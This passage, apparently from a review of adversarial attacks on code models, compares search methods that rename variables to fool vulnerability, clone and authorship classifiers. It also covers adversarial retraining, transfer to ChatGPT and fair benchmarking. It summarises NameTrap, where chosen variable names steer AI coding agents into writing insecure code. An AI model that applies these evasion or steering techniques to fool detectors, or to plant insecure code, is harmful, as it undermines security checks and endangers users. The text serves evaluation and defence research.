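Different searches fool the model on different programs. Wen and colleagues chart this overlap but don't say which way to read the chart, so the percentages here use the only reading that fits the success rates. Greedy search missed 14% of the programs on which genetic search fooled the model in both authorship attribution and problem classification, 15% in clone detection and 22% in vulnerability detection. Genetic search missed 3%, 6%, 10% and 20% of greedy search's successes on the same four tasks, in the same order. Greedy search missed at most 5% of beam search's successes on any task.

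A tester can find more failures by running two dissimilar searches. With code-based names, MHM succeeded on 65.95% of programs in vulnerability detection and beam search on 67.09%, but together they reached 85.17%. The genetic search and RNNS were the best pair overall, averaging 61.41% with code-based names and 56.17% with token-based ones.

Wen and colleagues report that this pair beats ALERT by about eight points. However, in their tests with token-based names, ALERT's success rates were identical to greedy search's, at 52.07% for authorship attribution and 52.15% for problem classification, so its genetic stage seems to have added nothing. In its developers' own tests, that stage added up to 14.7 points on authorship attribution. The benchmark's version of ALERT starts the genetic stage from greedy search's results, while the other pairs run two independent searches, which may partly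 explain the eight-point gap.

The article gives no query counts for the pairs. With token-based names, the genetic search and RNNS together should need at most 1,552 + 263 = 1,815 queries per program on average. That is only 17% more than the genetic search needs alone, and the success rate is almost seven percentage points higher.

The pairs also give a rough minimum for what greedy search misses. The best pair with token-based names, the genetic search and CodeAttack, averaged 56.70%. Greedy search's 45.14% is 80% of that, so it missed at least a fifth of what these searches could find. The true share could be much larger. Wen and colleagues did not run an exhaustive search on any of the programs, so their results can't show how many vulnerable programs every search missed.

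### Retraining on the adversarial examples

Wen and colleagues also tested adversarial fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on a mixture of original and adversarial programs. They used half of the test programs to create the training examples and kept the other half for evaluation. To measure robustness, they replayed adversarial examples made against the old model to see whether the new model still failed on them, and ran the search again to see whether the new model had other weaknesses.

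Retraining helped much more against replayed examples than against new searches. The replayed examples' average success rate fell to between 20% and 27%, depending on the search and the names. When the searches ran again on the retrained models, they still succeeded on 37.09% of programs on average. In vulnerability detection, greedy search with token-based names did slightly better against the retrained models than it had before retraining. An evaluation that only replays old examples can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

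Zhang and colleagues used RNNS to attack CodeBERT models that ALERT's developers had retrained. Its success rate was lower than on ordinary models in clone detection (12.90% compared with 46.50%) and authorship attribution (51.88% compared with 73.39%), but higher in vulnerability detection (95.37% compared with 69.18%).

A defence may work against one search and not another. After Zhang and colleagues retrained CodeBERT on RNNS's examples for Java250, MHM succeeded on 6.65% of programs and ALERT on 42.91%.

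The type of edit in the training examples also affects how well retrained models resist attack. Duan and colleagues retrained models on examples from several attacks and tested them on programs that Strike had edited. In vulnerability detection, models trained on Strike's own examples, which include structural edits, classified 68.62% of the programs correctly, compared with 50.84% for models trained on ALERT's renamings. The test replayed existing examples, so a new attack on the retrained models might succeed more often.

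The benchmark also reports large gains in accuracy after retraining, including 14 to 19 points in vulnerability detection. This is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues' retrained CodeBERT improved only from 63.76% to 65.14% on the same dataset. The benchmark's figures may include accuracy on adversarial programs, or the training and evaluation data may overlap. Either way, the figures are not good evidence that retraining makes a model more accurate on ordinary code.

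### Trying adversarial programs on other models

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the search never queried. In the benchmark, 33% of MHM's examples with token-based names transferred to another of the three small models, compared with 24% to 30% for the other searches. But MHM finds fewer examples, and every search produced transferable examples for only 12% to 15% of all programs that the model originally got right.

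Wen and colleagues also tested some of the adversarial programs on ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. They took ten programs from the authorship task for each search and source model, and asked ChatGPT whether two pieces of code had the same author. Programs from the genetic search with code-based names misled ChatGPT most often, causing wrong answers 42% of the time on average.

The 42% that the article's summary gives as the average transfer rate is the best result among 12 combinations of search and candidate list, and the mean over all 12 is about 18%. ChatGPT also had to answer a yes-or-no question, whereas the original models had to choose among 66 authors, so it could fail for different reasons. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. With ten programs, success rates should be multiples of 10%, but the reported rates include 4%, 16% and 31%, without an explanation. At most, the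 test shows that some of these renamings affected one old chatbot, and it is not reliable evidence about current large models.

Testers can also plan for transfer from the start. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), for example, describes an attack on code search engines that makes a chosen piece of code rank highly for a query. The attack optimises the code on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then uses the result against a different model.

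### Newer tests, including larger models

Duan and colleagues made the most careful recent comparison of complete attacks. They ran every experiment three times, and Strike's lead over the strongest rival was statistically significant in all nine combinations of task and model. But each attack kept its own edits and default settings, so the results don't isolate the effect of the search method.

They also tested two somewhat newer models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on vulnerability detection, though both are tiny by current standards. On the Qwen model, Strike succeeded on 99.96% of programs with 806 queries on average, and CODA on 96.18% with 1,549. Because both attacks came so close to 100%, their success rates are weak evidence of which search is better. The Qwen model was also a weak detector, with only 61.86% accuracy before any attack.

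For larger models, the available evidence is mostly about the choice of names or edits. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that renames variables to steer AI coding agents towards writing insecure code. Names chosen with a particular type of vulnerability in mind succeeded 31.1% of the time on average across six agents, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. For the coding agent Aider, the rates were 56.0%, 20.0% and 8.0%. Random names still succeeded 60.0% of the time with Claude Code for one type of flaw, insecure cryptography. The choice of names matters, as it does on small models, but this experiment doesn't compare ways of searching for them.

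*Acoda* (2026) compares a genetic algorithm with random selection for choosing obfuscations that stop language models for code from analysing a program. The genetic algorithm did better overall but worse on CodeGemma, where it succeeded on 50% of programs and random selection succeeded on 62%. *Acoda* attributes this to CodeGemma's relatively weak safety training.

A literature search found no study that runs greedy, beam and genetic search on a current large model with the same candidates and the same number of queries.

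### How to compare searches fairly

To isolate the effect of the search method, a tester should compare methods on the same programs, edit sites and candidate names, with the same objective and rule for success.

Attacks also need the same access to the model for a fair comparison. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) argues that ALERT is a "gray-box" attack because it takes its replacement names from the pre-trained model on which the tested model is based. If a rival attack lacks this access, some of ALERT's advantage may come from it.

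The validity checks should be identical too, since a search succeeds more easily if it can break programs. *Vulnerable Code Search* relies on keeping the structure of the syntax tree unchanged, but this wouldn't catch a new variable name that hides a field.

Running the programs is a stronger check. Duan and colleagues could do this for about 88% of the vulnerability-detection programs they attacked. Between 98.4% and 98.8% of the edited versions kept the original outcome, such as a clean exit or the same type of crash. Counting only these versions lowered Strike's success rate by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

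Every search should get the same query budget, which should include the queries used to rank variables. Testers should separately report any calls an attack makes to other models. Strike makes 3.7 to 5.4 requests per program to the language model that writes its edits, and none of them counts as a query to the tested model.

Plotting the share of programs fooled against the number of queries shows how success depends on the query budget, which a single average can't. One run per search is enough to draw the whole curve, provided the query at which each attack first succeeds is recorded. The following results for 100 programs are invented.

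| Queries allowed per program | Fooled by greedy search | Fooled by genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 12 |
| 156 | 45 | 28 |
| 600 | 45 | 46 |
| 1,600 | 45 | 51 |

Greedy search is better with a small query budget, and genetic search is better with a large one. Duan and colleagues plot success against queries, but they show only one average point for each attack, so their plot can't show the query budget at which one attack overtakes another.

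Greedy search also stops improving once it has tried every variable, which leaves much of a large query budget unused. It could use the remaining queries for more runs with the variables in different orders. In the benchmark, the genetic search's 1,552 queries would be enough for about six average greedy runs. Random search should also get the full budget, instead of eight queries per program. For programs small enough to search exhaustively, the tester can add the true optimum to the comparison and count the failures that every other search missed.

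Finally, the tester should compare the searches program by program, because the same success rates can be stronger or weaker evidence of a real difference. Suppose the genetic search succeeds on five more of 109 programs than greedy search does. If it succeeds on every program that greedy search does, plus five more, a gap of at least five in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If it succeeds on 25 programs where greedy search fails but fails on 20 where greedy search succeeds, a gap that large would occur by chance about 55% of the time.
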